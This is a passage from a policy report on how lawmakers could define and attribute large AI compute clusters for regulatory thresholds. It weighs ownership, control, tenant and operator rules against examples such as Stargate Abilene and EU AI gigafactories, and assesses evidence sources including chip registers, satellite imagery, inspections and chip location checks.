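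In the affiliates rule, the bureau kept a clear ownership percentage for most cases and used warnings and individual listings for the rest. That is workable for exporters, who have to screen many customers and rarely see their contracts. Under a cluster law, regulators would be questioning the chip owners, who have those contracts, so they could ask directly about control.

A control test is hard to apply because companies will dispute who has control. Two partners may each insist that the other is in charge, and a shareholder agreement can run to hundreds of pages of vetoes and exceptions. The Environmental Protection Agency has spent decades refining what common control means in air pollution rules.

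Lawmakers could reduce these disputes by presuming, for example, that anyone with at least 25 per cent of the votes, or with the right to run the site, is in control unless they prove otherwise. A regulator could also rule on an agreement before the partners sign it. With a threshold as high as 10²⁰ operations per second, there would be few cases to decide. The bureau thought in 2024 that at most 15 companies exceeded its reporting thresholds, and even if there are now several times as many, officials could read all of their agreements.

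A more basic objection is that company-wide totals count chips together even when they have no technical connection. Suppose X also owned 45,000 H100s in Finland, used to answer customers' questions. With Site A, its total would be 105,000, above the threshold, though its largest site had only 60,000 and the two sites had never been used together. A cloud company with a hundred sites of 2,000 chips each would have twice the capacity needed to reach the threshold, but no single site could train a very large model quickly. A law requiring armed guards at every site in a covered cluster would require them at a hundred ordinary data centres.

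Counting all of a company's chips together is a mistake for security duties, which a location test suits better. But a government that wants to know who could start a very large training run next month has good reason to count them together, since a company can reassign its chips and may be able to connect its sites. The government could require a single annual report based on the company's total without attaching any duty to the individual sites.

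Company-wide totals also make it harder to evade a threshold by splitting up hardware. Tang and Tran report that experts in their working group considered a sensitive job divided among about ten clusters. To catch it, officials might need to lower the monitoring threshold for each cluster tenfold, which would bring many more researchers and start-ups under scrutiny. If one company owns all ten clusters, an ownership test adds them together at the original threshold. The test fails if a company instead rents the clusters from ten unrelated cloud providers, because each provider counts only its own chips. Finding the common customer could mean comparing payment details and patterns of use across providers, and Tang and Tran warn that this would expose the activity of many lawful users.

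### Sites A and B

Company X owns all of Site A's 60,000 chips and half of the joint venture that owns Site B's 50,000. Whether the two sites count as one cluster under this test depends on how the rule treats a stake of exactly 50 per cent, regardless of the distance between the sites or the speed of their link.

| Rule for adding B's chips to X's total | X's total | Above 10²⁰ operations per second? |
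|---|---|---|
| X must have title to the chips | 60,000 | No |
| X must own more than 50 per cent of the venture | 60,000 | No |
| X must own at least 50 per cent of the venture | 110,000 | Yes |
| X counts its percentage of the venture's chips | 85,000 | No |
| X must control the venture, and its directors have the deciding vote | 110,000 | Yes |
| X must control the venture, but X and fund Y can block each other | 60,000, or 110,000 if joint control counts | Only if joint control counts |

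Equal partners are common in joint ventures, so drafters should choose deliberately between "more than" and "at least" 50 per cent. The affiliates rule used "at least", under which X could take Site B out of its total by selling Y a single share. If X kept its board seats and its right to use the chips, the sale would change almost nothing else, which is a good reason to combine the percentage with a test of control.

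Under the "at least 50 per cent" wording, all of B's chips also count towards fund Y's total. If Y owned half of another venture with 55,000 chips, its total would be 105,000, above the threshold, even though Y is an investor that may never have trained a model. Y could accurately report how many chips its ventures own, but it might not know what runs on them.

None of these rules adds Site C to X's total, because Z owns the 30,000 chips there. X is training on 140,000 chips, but its highest total under any row of the table is 110,000.

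## Joint ventures, consortia and leased capacity

Ownership tests work best when one company pays for the chips, owns them, runs the building and decides what to train. In the largest AI projects, several companies often share these roles. A chipmaker or a fund may supply the money, a cloud company may own the chips, a developer of industrial sites may run the buildings, and an AI laboratory may decide what to train. In addition to an aggregation rule, lawmakers then need an attribution rule to determine which company's total includes the chips.

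### Developers that own few of their chips

Some of the companies that train the leading models own almost no hardware. The table is based on estimates of the computing capacity five developers were using at the end of 2025, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90 per cent range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
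| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 0.55–0.70 million | xAI, now part of SpaceX |

OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 2.9 million H100-equivalents, roughly 29 times the threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second at 16 bits. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) reports that their cloud partners own virtually all of that capacity. A rule based on legal ownership would therefore attribute almost nothing to two of the three largest users. It would attribute most of the world's AI chips to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which by Epoch AI's calculation owned 71 per cent of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

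An owner's total also overstates what its own laboratory can use. Google divides its chips between DeepMind, products such as search, and cloud customers that include Anthropic. SpaceX develops its own models but rents some of its capacity to two competitors, Anthropic and Google. Some leases also form chains, as when Microsoft rents chips from smaller cloud companies and then rents them to its own customers.

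The legal owner of a data centre can be hard to identify. Epoch AI attributes ownership "informally" because outside investors may own part of a data centre through a joint venture or a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists to hold one asset. Some of xAI's data centres have joint owners, and Meta's planned Hyperion site will too.

### Three real projects

The next table sets out the roles in three large projects. Stargate is OpenAI's programme of very large data centres, and its campus in Abilene, Texas, is already running. PORTS-Pike is a planned campus on the site of a former uranium enrichment plant in Ohio. New Carlisle, Indiana, is the main campus Amazon has built for Anthropic.

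| | Stargate Abilene | PORTS-Pike | New Carlisle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Oracle | SB Energy owns the data centre; chip owner not announced | Amazon |
| Operator | Not listed | SB Energy, perhaps with OpenAI | Amazon |
| Tenant | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Investors and guarantors | Not listed | SoftBank, OpenAI and Nvidia | Not listed |
| Size | 1,019,000 H100-equivalents | 8 gigawatts of computing equipment planned | 818,000 H100-equivalents |

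The figures for Abilene and New Carlisle come from Epoch AI, which names one owner for each site. The roles at PORTS-Pike come from the companies' announcements of August 2026. SB Energy, which SoftBank backs, will build the data centre and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years (SB Energy, 2026). The first 800 megawatts should be ready in 2028 (OpenAI, 2026), and part of the campus will stand on land that the US Department of Energy controls. At full size, the campus would have more than six times as much power for computing as Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre today.

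None of the companies has announced who will own the chips, which may cost more than everything else on the campus. In *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, Nvidia expects to sell about 1.5 million processors, for $150 billion to $200 billion, each time the tenant equips the first 4.25 gigawatts with a new generation of hardware. Even at the 16-bit speed of Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 chip, that many processors could do 6 × 10²¹ operations per second, 60 times the 10²⁰ threshold. The campus would exceed the threshold under any aggregation rule, so the attribution rule would matter mainly for deciding who had to report it.

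It is also unclear who the operator will be. SB Energy said it would "build, own and operate the data center", while Nvidia said OpenAI would "build and operate a world-class AI factory" there. Both statements can be true if SB Energy runs the buildings, power and cooling, and OpenAI runs the computers. But if a law put duties on "the operator" without defining the term, each company could argue that the duties belonged to the other.

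Nvidia is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy, whose existing investors are SoftBank and OpenAI, so OpenAI partly owns the company it leases from. Fortune's *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (2026) reports that Nvidia will support some lease and power payments and guarantee the value of parts of the infrastructure if OpenAI defaults. Data Center World's *Data Center Digest* puts Nvidia's reported backing at $120 billion.

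A guarantee carries no shares or votes, so a percentage rule wouldn't count it, but a control test might. The campus will use only Nvidia's processors, and if OpenAI left, another tenant could take over the capacity. If the contracts let Nvidia choose that tenant, officials would have some reason to call Nvidia a controlling party, even though it doesn't plan to train models there.

Anthropic, for example, spreads its capacity across several suppliers. At the end of 2025, the Indiana campus had about 470,000 H100-equivalents, roughly 40 per cent of Anthropic's estimated total. Anthropic was probably also the only user of an Amazon site in Mississippi with about 200,000. Google supplied much of the rest, and SpaceX and CoreWeave became suppliers in 2026. Data Center World also reports more than a dozen recent leases, including a $45 billion agreement for 460 megawatts at the cloud company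 Nscale's campus in West Virginia.

Each supplier knows how much capacity it rents to Anthropic, but only Anthropic can easily add up the total. Epoch AI had to base its estimate of the total largely on a memo to investors in which OpenAI guessed Anthropic's capacity. The top of Epoch AI's range is about twice the bottom.

### Counting all the chips for every partner

Suppose four companies each own a quarter of a venture with 200,000 H100s and take turns using the whole cluster. Each can train a model on 200,000 chips, so a rule that counts all the chips for every partner correctly describes what each one can do. The rule also prevents a company from getting below a threshold by selling stakes while keeping its access.

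The drawback is double counting, as with jointly controlled companies. The four reports would add up to 800,000 chips unless each listed the venture's chips separately.

Deciding who counts as a partner is harder. If SoftBank, OpenAI and Nvidia each had to count all of PORTS-Pike because they had invested in SB Energy, the campus would appear in three companies' totals, although only OpenAI is due to use it. A minimum stake would exclude small investors but bring back the arguments over percentages. A partner that helps run the venture can get a chip count at any time, but a passive investor may see only the annual accounts, so the law would have to give investors a right to the figures they must report.

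### Shares in proportion to equity

If each partner counts only its percentage of the chips, the totals add up correctly, so the method suits national statistics and quotas. To apply it, an official needs only the list of shareholders and a count of the chips.

Dividing a venture's chips among its partners works badly for a threshold. If four equal partners own a cluster of 200,000 H100s, each would count 50,000 and none would reach the threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second, although the cluster has about twice that capacity. Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring the venture itself to report, but a partner with more chips elsewhere would still leave the venture's chips out of its own total.

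A partner's percentage of the shares can be a poor guide to how much it uses the chips. A partner with a quarter of the shares might have the right to use all 200,000 chips for a quarter of the year. It could then finish in three months a training run that would take a year on 50,000 chips. Another partner might invest only for the profits and never use the chips. A rule based on shareholdings would also assign no chips to lenders and guarantors, however much of the project depended on them.

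### Counting by operator

The operator can count the chips, show an inspector round and cut off the power. Most sites have one operator, so counting chips by operator would count few of them twice. It also makes sense to make the operator responsible for guards, locks and protection against theft. California's vetoed SB 1047 would also have required operators to check large customers.

Operators are less useful for finding large training runs. If a developer rented 20,000 H100s from each of seven operators, it would have 140,000, but no operator's records would show that total. An operator with hundreds of small customers could also be far above the threshold without hosting any large training runs. An operator knows how many chips it has and how much power they draw, but it may not know what a customer is computing.

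Partners could also hire a small contractor to run the site. The owners would then have no duty of their own, and a fine would do little to deter a contractor with few assets. A law could prevent this by making the owners liable for an operator they chose.

### Counting by tenant

A tenant rule counts the chips toward the total of the company that decides what to train. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to count nearly all the capacity they use, and the developer with seven suppliers would have to report 140,000 chips. The tenant signs the leases and pays the bills, so it can add up the total more easily than anyone else.

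This rule misses chips without a tenant. A cloud company could fill a hall with 110,000 H100s, and nobody would have to count them until a customer leased them. The owner should therefore count any chips it hasn't leased, including those between leases. Lawmakers also need a rule for short leases, since a developer might rent 100,000 extra chips for only three weeks. One option is to have developers report the highest capacity they held at any time during the quarter.

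When chips are leased through a chain of companies, they should count for the last company in the chain that chooses the workload. Otherwise, chips that Microsoft rents from a smaller company and then rents to a customer would count for both Microsoft and the customer.

Chips that cloud companies use to sell a developer's models are hard to assign to one company. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own chips for its own customers, and Amazon and Google do the same with Anthropic's. Epoch AI points out that the developer may be unable to move those chips to research. It estimates that Microsoft's use of OpenAI's models may take up to about a quarter as much capacity as OpenAI's own fleet, which would be more than 400,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If the aim is to find out who could start a large training run, these chips should probably count toward Microsoft's total, because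 Microsoft could reassign them.

### One report from a named lead

The partners could instead name one company to report for the whole project. That company would count every chip once and list who owned, ran and used it. Officials could then question a single company and see the whole arrangement in one document.

The lead can report only what its partners tell it, and partners that compete with each other may not want to share details of their work. They could send confidential information straight to the regulator and give the lead only the number of chips. The law would also have to cover cases where the lead reports wrongly or not at all. If every partner remained liable until the regulator had received an accurate report, the partners would have a reason to choose a competent lead.

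A lead's report covers one project, so it doesn't show how many chips a company uses across several. Suppose a developer used 60,000 H100s in each of three ventures, each with a different lead. All three reports would be below the threshold, although the developer was using 180,000 chips in total. To find that total, officials would need every report to list all its tenants.

### Company X's total under each rule

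The next table applies the five rules to the three-site project. The operator of Site B is uncertain, so the table includes one case in which Company X runs it and another in which the joint venture hires the cloud company Z to run it. X is the only user of all three sites. The totals leave out any chips that Z and the fund Y have elsewhere.

| Rule | X | Y | Z | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every partner, owners only | 110,000 | 50,000 | 30,000 | 190,000 |
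| Every partner, including tenants | 140,000 | 50,000 | 30,000 | 220,000 |
| In proportion to equity | 85,000 | 25,000 | 30,000 | 140,000 |
| Operator, if X runs Site B | 110,000 | 0 | 30,000 | 140,000 |
| Operator, if Z runs Site B | 60,000 | 0 | 80,000 | 140,000 |
| Tenant | 140,000 | 0 | 0 | 140,000 |
| Named lead, if X reports for all three sites | 140,000 | 0 | 0 | 140,000 |

X falls below the threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second, about 101,000 H100s, if regulators divide the venture's chips among the partners by equity, or if they use an operator rule and the venture hires Z to run Site B. Hiring Z would change who employed the technicians, but X would still be training the same model on the same chips, which is a good reason not to use an operator rule alone to find large developers.

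What a named lead reports depends on how the partners define the project. If they treated only the joint venture as a shared project, its lead would report 50,000 chips at Site B, X would report 60,000 at Site A, and Z would report 30,000 at Site C. No report would reach the threshold. The law would still need an aggregation rule for deciding which sites belong in one report.

### Groups in the 2024 Commerce proposal

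The Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule of 2024, published in the Federal Register, applied the word "company" to corporations, partnerships, associations and "any other organized group of persons", including universities and research centres. Partners that had signed a consortium agreement without setting up a new company could therefore have counted together as a company.

It is less clear that such a group would have had to report. The duty fell on "covered U.S. persons", which for organisations meant entities organised under US law. A consortium that existed only as a contract might not have been such an entity, though its American members would have been covered separately. Similarly, if AMD, Cisco and the Saudi company HUMAIN had incorporated their venture in Saudi Arabia, the venture would not have been covered, but the two American partners would have been.

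The duty also applied to anyone in that category "coming into possession of" a large cluster, so it could cover parties that gained control of the hardware without buying it. For example, some data centres are collateral for loans, and a bank that repossessed one would have come into possession of a cluster. As under Executive Order 14110, a tenant probably would not have possessed the chips it rented. OpenAI might therefore not have had to report a cluster in Oracle's building, although it would have had to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations.

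The proposal didn't define affiliates or specify which partner should report a shared cluster. Suppose officials had treated Sites A and B as one cluster because of their fast link. X possessed the chips at A and the joint venture possessed those at B, so neither possessed the whole cluster. X might have had to report it for having "developed" it, but the venture could reasonably have argued that it had nothing to report.

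After giving notice, a company had to report any new activity in each of the next seven quarters, or confirm that there was none. A partner that sold its stake would have kept filing for almost two years, and officials could have used those filings to notice when a venture's membership changed.

### Consortia that build a model

The EU's AI Act puts its duties on the provider of a model, whoever owns the chips. A provider is a company or other body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), a company that releases a model another company developed on its behalf is the provider, and the provider of a consortium's model is usually the coordinator.

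X would therefore be the provider of a model that it trained and released, even though it does not own the chips at Site C and owns only part of the venture at Site B. This resembles the tenant rule, except that one organisation is named as the lead when several share the work.

A partner can become a provider later by changing the model. The Commission's rough test is whether the change takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. X's 30-day run took 1.08 × 10²⁶ operations, so a third is 3.6 × 10²⁵. If fund Y took a copy and trained it further for its own purposes, using all of Site B at 30 per cent of top speed, it would pass that figure after about four weeks. Y would then have its own duties for the modified model.

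These rules work because a model usually reaches the market under somebody's name. But the partners in a cluster may never release anything under a shared name, and a regulator that wants to know about the hardware before training begins can't wait for a release.

### The EU's AI gigafactories

The EU has also written rules for consortium-run computing facilities. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (Council of the European Union, 2026) took effect in January 2026 and allows public funding for "AI gigafactories", large facilities that can handle every stage of work on very large models. A Council note, *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025), gives each gigafactory an indicative size of more than 100,000 advanced AI chips and a cost of €3 billion to €5 billion. The EU's largest existing "AI factory" has 25,000 chips.

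The regulation gives the parties separate roles:

- The consortium sets up and operates the gigafactory. It can be a group of organisations with a written agreement or a new company.
- The coordinator represents the consortium and signs the contract with the EU. It must have its headquarters in the EU and be under the control of people or companies established there.
- The hosting entity, which the consortium chooses, hosts and operates the facility.
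- The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a public body that funds European supercomputers, represents the EU and the participating countries.

One gigafactory can have several sites, in one country or in more than one. The Council added this option to the Commission's original proposal during negotiations. A single consortium must operate all the sites, which must work as "an integrated technical entity" and have very fast connections. At least one site must be large enough to be a gigafactory by itself. The regulation sets no maximum distance between sites and no minimum connection speed.

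Each country in a cross-border project needs its own hosting entity, which is responsible to the EU for the EU money it receives. The consortium's agreement must divide the other liabilities and responsibilities among the hosts. A body of public representatives must approve any major change in ownership or control, so the partners can't restructure the venture on their own after winning the contract.

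The EU can pay up to 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment, and the participating countries must at least match what it pays. The Joint Undertaking owns the EU-funded part for at least five years, unless the EU buys access time instead. The law gives the EU and the participating countries access in proportion to their contributions, so counting chips by share of funding would be fairly accurate here. Even so, 17 per cent of the time on 100,000 chips could mean 17,000 chips all year or all 100,000 for 62 days, depending on the access rules.

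Members of a consortium want their sites to count as one gigafactory so that they qualify for funding. Requiring one full-sized site stops them from linking ten small halls and asking for the same support. In a law that capped or monitored clusters, the same requirement would create a loophole, because a company could link ten halls of 20,000 chips each and the law would not treat them as one facility.

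Suppose all three of X's sites were in one EU country and X, Y and Z formed a consortium. The shared training run would be good evidence of an integrated system, though officials might not accept the 200-gigabit link to Site C as fast enough. The size of the sites would be a bigger problem. According to the regulation's preamble, a gigafactory should have at least three to four times as many advanced chips as the most powerful AI factories, which means at least 75,000 on the Council's figures. Site A has only 60,000, so the project would not qualify despite having 140,000 chips in total. It might qualify if the partners moved 15,000 chips from Site B to Site A.

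## How a regulator can establish which chips belong together

Depending on which of the four tests they apply, officials have to prove where the chips are, how they connect, what they are running or who controls them. Different parties hold the evidence, and some have more reason than others to keep the total low.

| Fact | Best evidence | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Permits, land records, satellite images | Local authorities, and anyone who buys the images |
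| Link | Fibre contracts, network diagrams, traffic records | Site operators and telecoms companies |
| Use | Job schedules, training logs | The tenant |
| Control | Invoices, leases, shareholder and operating agreements | The owners, their partners and their lenders |

### Reports from companies and their staff

A company that trains a model knows nearly all of this about its own chips, so the cheapest approach is to require companies to report it and punish false reports. Governments have mostly done only this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* looked at the EU's AI Act, Executive Order 14110 and Britain's voluntary scheme, and found that none had an independent technical way to check companies' figures.

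A fine deters false reports only if officials have some chance of detecting them. A reporting form should therefore require details that officials can check with someone else. The seller has the chips' serial numbers, the telecoms company knows the speed of the cable, and the cloud company has a copy of the lease. None of these details reveals how a model works, so disclosing them poses only a modest risk to trade secrets. A training schedule is more sensitive, because a competitor could use it to guess when the next model is coming.

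Foreign data centres with advance approval to receive controlled chips must keep inventory logs and report to the Bureau of Industry and Security twice a year, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026). For other exports, the bureau can look up past shipments, but its record-keeping rules don't require a current list of the chips at a site.

Employees can expose a false report. In May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would create a programme to encourage whistleblowers to report illegal exports (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). A similar programme for clusters could produce evidence of how chips are used and who controls them, since an engineer who schedules jobs knows whether two sites are training one model.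 But officials can't count on getting tips and must corroborate any they get, and an informant may hand over trade secrets unrelated to the violation.

### Registers of chips

A chip register would list each chip's serial number and owner and record every sale and transfer. An ownership test requires officials to add up a company's chips, and the register would let them do this without relying on the company's own count. It could also show where the chips are if owners had to enter the site where they installed each one. It would not show how the chips are connected or used, and for leased chips it would need separate entries for the operator and the tenant.

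Avellar and Grunewald want the bureau to set up a central register of chips, ideally including resales abroad. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates registers as "near-term", meaning they need engineering work but no basic research. Registration would be easiest to start at the factory, because fewer than two dozen plants could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023.

Older chips are harder to trace. Epoch AI estimates that companies had bought more than 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026 (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*). Some chips went straight from Nvidia to the customer, but others passed through a server maker, a distributor and one of many small resellers.

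Officials could test the register by asking an owner to send in a particular chip within 24 to 48 hours. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective, though nobody has used it to enforce export controls. Data centres already remove faulty chips, and in one group of 1,056 Nvidia chips, operators replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, Site A would replace about 270 of its 60,000 chips a year, and the register would have to record those changes.

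A register would also give officials detailed records of every company's purchases. Companies would want strict limits on who could read them, and corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse them.

### What cloud companies can confirm

Cloud companies keep records for billing and fraud detection. These include the type and number of chips a customer uses, the hours, the network layout and the power draw. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates the records as usable now. They are good evidence of how much capacity a customer rents and of the links inside one company's network. But Z's records cover only Site C, not what X does at Sites A and B.

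Under one proposal, cloud companies would count each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. Suppose the warning came at 20 per cent of California's 10²⁶ operations. If Site C's 30,000 chips ran at 30 per cent of their top speed, Z would have to issue it after 26 days. Officials would then know to ask X where the rest of its chips were.

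Customer checks like those in SB 1047 provide evidence of who controls the chips, especially if they also cover the customer's ultimate owners and key staff. Avellar and Grunewald rate thorough checks as an established method with medium effectiveness, but they describe checks that the seller makes before export, which can't reveal what happens later. For cloud customers, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates the checks as near-term because separate providers would have to coordinate.

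Software can also estimate from power and network use whether chips are training a model. In tests where the cloud company cooperated, it was right 95 per cent of the time across ten kinds of model. This could show that Sites A and C were both training models, but not that they were training the same one. Officials might find out whether they were by comparing the amount and destination of each site's traffic. Kryś and colleagues expect this to be difficult unless cloud companies share information, and sharing it would also expose lawful customers' activity.

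### Satellite images and power data

Large AI data centres are easy to recognise from above because they usually have cooling units outside or on the roof, rows of backup generators and a substation. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, analysts count the cooling units and fans, estimate the power available for computing, and work out how many chips that power could run. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. But at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts first misidentified the type of cooler and got an impossible 1.5 gigawatts.

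Epoch AI's analysis suggests that 80 per cent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Site A, that would mean an estimate between 54 and 106 megawatts, or about 43,000 to 84,000 H100s. If the estimates for A and B were wrong in the same direction, their combined total could range from 79,000 to 154,000, so an analyst could not tell from the images whether the two sites together exceeded the threshold of 101,000.

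On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its data centre database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent. The figure was 44 per cent in September, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Its older database of GPU clusters covered much less in early 2025, and coverage varied between companies. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) puts it at 43 per cent for Meta, 10 per cent for Amazon's cloud business, less than 4 per cent for Google's TPUs and zero for Apple.

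The newer database still has several gaps:

- Many data centres below 100 megawatts get little publicity, so analysts may miss them.
- Some local governments don't put permits online.
- Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, though one can hold tens of thousands of chips.
- Leases are often secret, so analysts may not know who uses a site or how much of it.

Publicity can also make owners less open. Epoch AI hides the names of Chinese systems in its cluster database, partly because attention from American think tanks had reportedly made Chinese organisations disclose less.

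Electricity meters would give more accurate figures than counting fans in satellite images, and utilities already have the readings. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates power monitoring as usable now for finding large facilities. Power monitoring is weaker evidence of what a facility is being used for, because a climate simulation can draw power in much the same way as a training run, and researchers have not yet published a false-alarm rate. Satellite images intrude little on companies' privacy, but hourly meter readings could reveal when a company was training a model.

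### Who runs data centres outside the United States

Even the operator is often hard to identify from public sources. For *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2026), Richardson, Yi and colleagues compiled a registry of 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the US, in 123 countries and worth $360 billion, up to the third quarter of 2024. They asked an AI search tool a standard question about each of 193 countries, searched by hand where the tool found nothing clear, and reviewed every entry themselves.

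The researchers counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services there.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% |
| Company from the host country | 10% | 11% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | Negligible |
| None identified | 53% | 36% |

A government can claim legal authority over its own companies abroad, so the US could get records from foreign sites through their American operators. Another study estimated that 54 per cent of the world's computing capacity is in the US. Richardson and colleagues added 48 per cent of the remainder and calculated that the US might be able to claim jurisdiction over about 76 per cent. The figure is rough because it uses investment in place of capacity and the registry is weak on China. The host country may also object to the US claiming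 jurisdiction.

The last row of the table matters more for applying an ownership or operator rule. Eight researchers could not name an operator for over half of the projects, though some projects were only plans and may not have had an operator yet. The registry also has no consistent unit for a site, because some entries cover several facilities and others cover one.

### Inspections

An inspector can count chips, read serial numbers and see whose staff run the building. With the operator's network diagrams, the inspector can also check which cables leave the building and what each one connects to. Inspections are strong evidence of where chips are and useful evidence of how they are connected. They reveal less about what the chips are used for, since a rack looks the same whichever model it is training.

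Under Avellar and Grunewald's procedure, the company first sends an inventory and a map of the racks. Inspectors then check a random sample of serial numbers, make sure the machines work, and photograph them. The sample can be fairly small. If 1 per cent of the chips on Site A's list were missing, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one.

Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections as established, highly effective and invasive. Inspections are also expensive for the bureau. The administration has requested $450 million for the whole bureau in 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald think would still leave it short of money. They suggest using accredited private auditors, but no accreditation system exists yet. A live video tour costs less and is moderately effective. Both methods may reveal equipment layouts and other customers' machines, so both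 would need confidentiality rules.

Inspecting known sites isn't enough to establish which chips belong together, because an inspector could check every rack at Site A without learning that Site B existed. The International Atomic Energy Agency had a similar problem when it concentrated on the facilities that countries had declared, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear programme. It later began to consider a wider range of information about each country.

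### Location checks built into chips

Advanced AI chips contain a cryptographic key that lets them prove their identity to a server. If the server's location is known, a chip's reply time limits how far away the chip can be. At the speed of light in fibre, a reply after 1 millisecond means at most 100 km of cable separates them. Several servers can narrow the area further. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) applies this method to rented chips and rejects any claimed location outside the area the measured times allow.

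The method is better at showing which country a chip is in than which of two neighbouring buildings. A chip at Site C would need at least 9 milliseconds to answer a server beside Site A. The 8 km between A and B adds only 0.08 milliseconds, which normal delays in network equipment could easily obscure. *5G CATS* (2026) notes that current schemes report only whether a chip is inside or outside an authorised region. This is suitable for export controls, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether two nearby sites count as one cluster.

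NVIDIA is developing optional software for monitoring large groups of its chips. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reported that the software could estimate a chip's location from reply times, starting with the Blackwell generation. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost of such a system at under $1 million for the chips' built-in software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Citing the same earlier study, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives less than $1 million over several years. Both sums are very small next to the price of a large cluster. The check reveals little about a customer's work, but it works only once the chip is installed and connected.

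Congress may soon require location checks for exported chips. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would accept site audits, certification by an American company or timed replies. A House committee approved a later version in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In December the House included the bill in its annual defence legislation, as AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) reports.

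The Semiconductor Industry Association called the Chip Security Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Rep. Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Rehman objects that the committee's version mentions "periodic" inspections but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice (*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). The bill covers only exported chips, so it would provide no new evidence about a cluster in Ohio.

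### Which measures are ready

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sorts 20 measures into four levels: usable now, near-term, needing research and development, and speculative. Avellar and Grunewald consider methods that officials could introduce within about a year, and rate how well each works and how intrusive it is. The table combines both sets of ratings.

| Measure | Fact it helps establish | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* | Avellar and Grunewald |
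|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud records | Rented capacity, some links | Usable now | Audits of them: medium, relatively invasive |
| Power monitoring | Place and rough size | Usable now | Not rated |
| On-site inspection | Place, some links | Usable now | High, invasive |
| Customer checks | Control | Near-term | Medium, not invasive |
| Chip register | Ownership, recorded place | Near-term | Not rated separately |
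| Timed location checks | Region | Near-term | High, not invasive |
| Operation counters on chips | Amount of use | Needs research | Not rated |
| Cryptographic proof of training | Use | Needs research | Not rated |

Evidence about how the chips are used is the least developed. Counters that officials could trust might take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and another 4 years to become widespread. An operator can already use chips such as the H100 to prove some facts about a job without revealing the model, but not yet when the job runs on many chips at once. With further work, this method could let X prove that A and B were running separate jobs without showing anyone its code.

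Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that governments can already observe much of a rival's investment in computing and power, but not what the machines are doing. Governments could not verify treaty rules about data centre computations today, though Harack and colleagues think they could after about five years of serious effort. A national regulator is in a better position, because it can demand a company's records and question its staff.

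### Whether multi-site training will hide large clusters

Some researchers worry that regulators will lose sight of large training runs as companies and volunteers learn to spread them over many sites. Most monitoring methods assume one big data centre. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software that recognises training becomes less accurate when several cloud companies share a run. It also discusses the sceptic Mueller, who argues that AI computing is just distributed computing, so governing it would require unrealistic control over computing in general.

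Barnett adds that the absolute number of untracked chips matters, even if governments can find most chips. If governments lost track of 5 per cent of 15 million H100-equivalents, the missing 750,000 would have a combined performance more than seven times the threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second.

Even if a company spreads its chips across several sites, somebody still has to buy and power them. Kryś and colleagues point out that training with fewer exchanges between sites changes how companies can use their chips, but doesn't reduce the number they need. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt of computing power. At the Abilene campus's ratio of chips to power, 101,000 H100-equivalents need about 82 megawatts, which would cost $3.1 billion at that rate. If the chips were divided among ten sites, the invoices, loans and electricity contracts would still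 add up to roughly the same total. Barnett also accepts that most AI computing capacity is now in relatively few large data centres.

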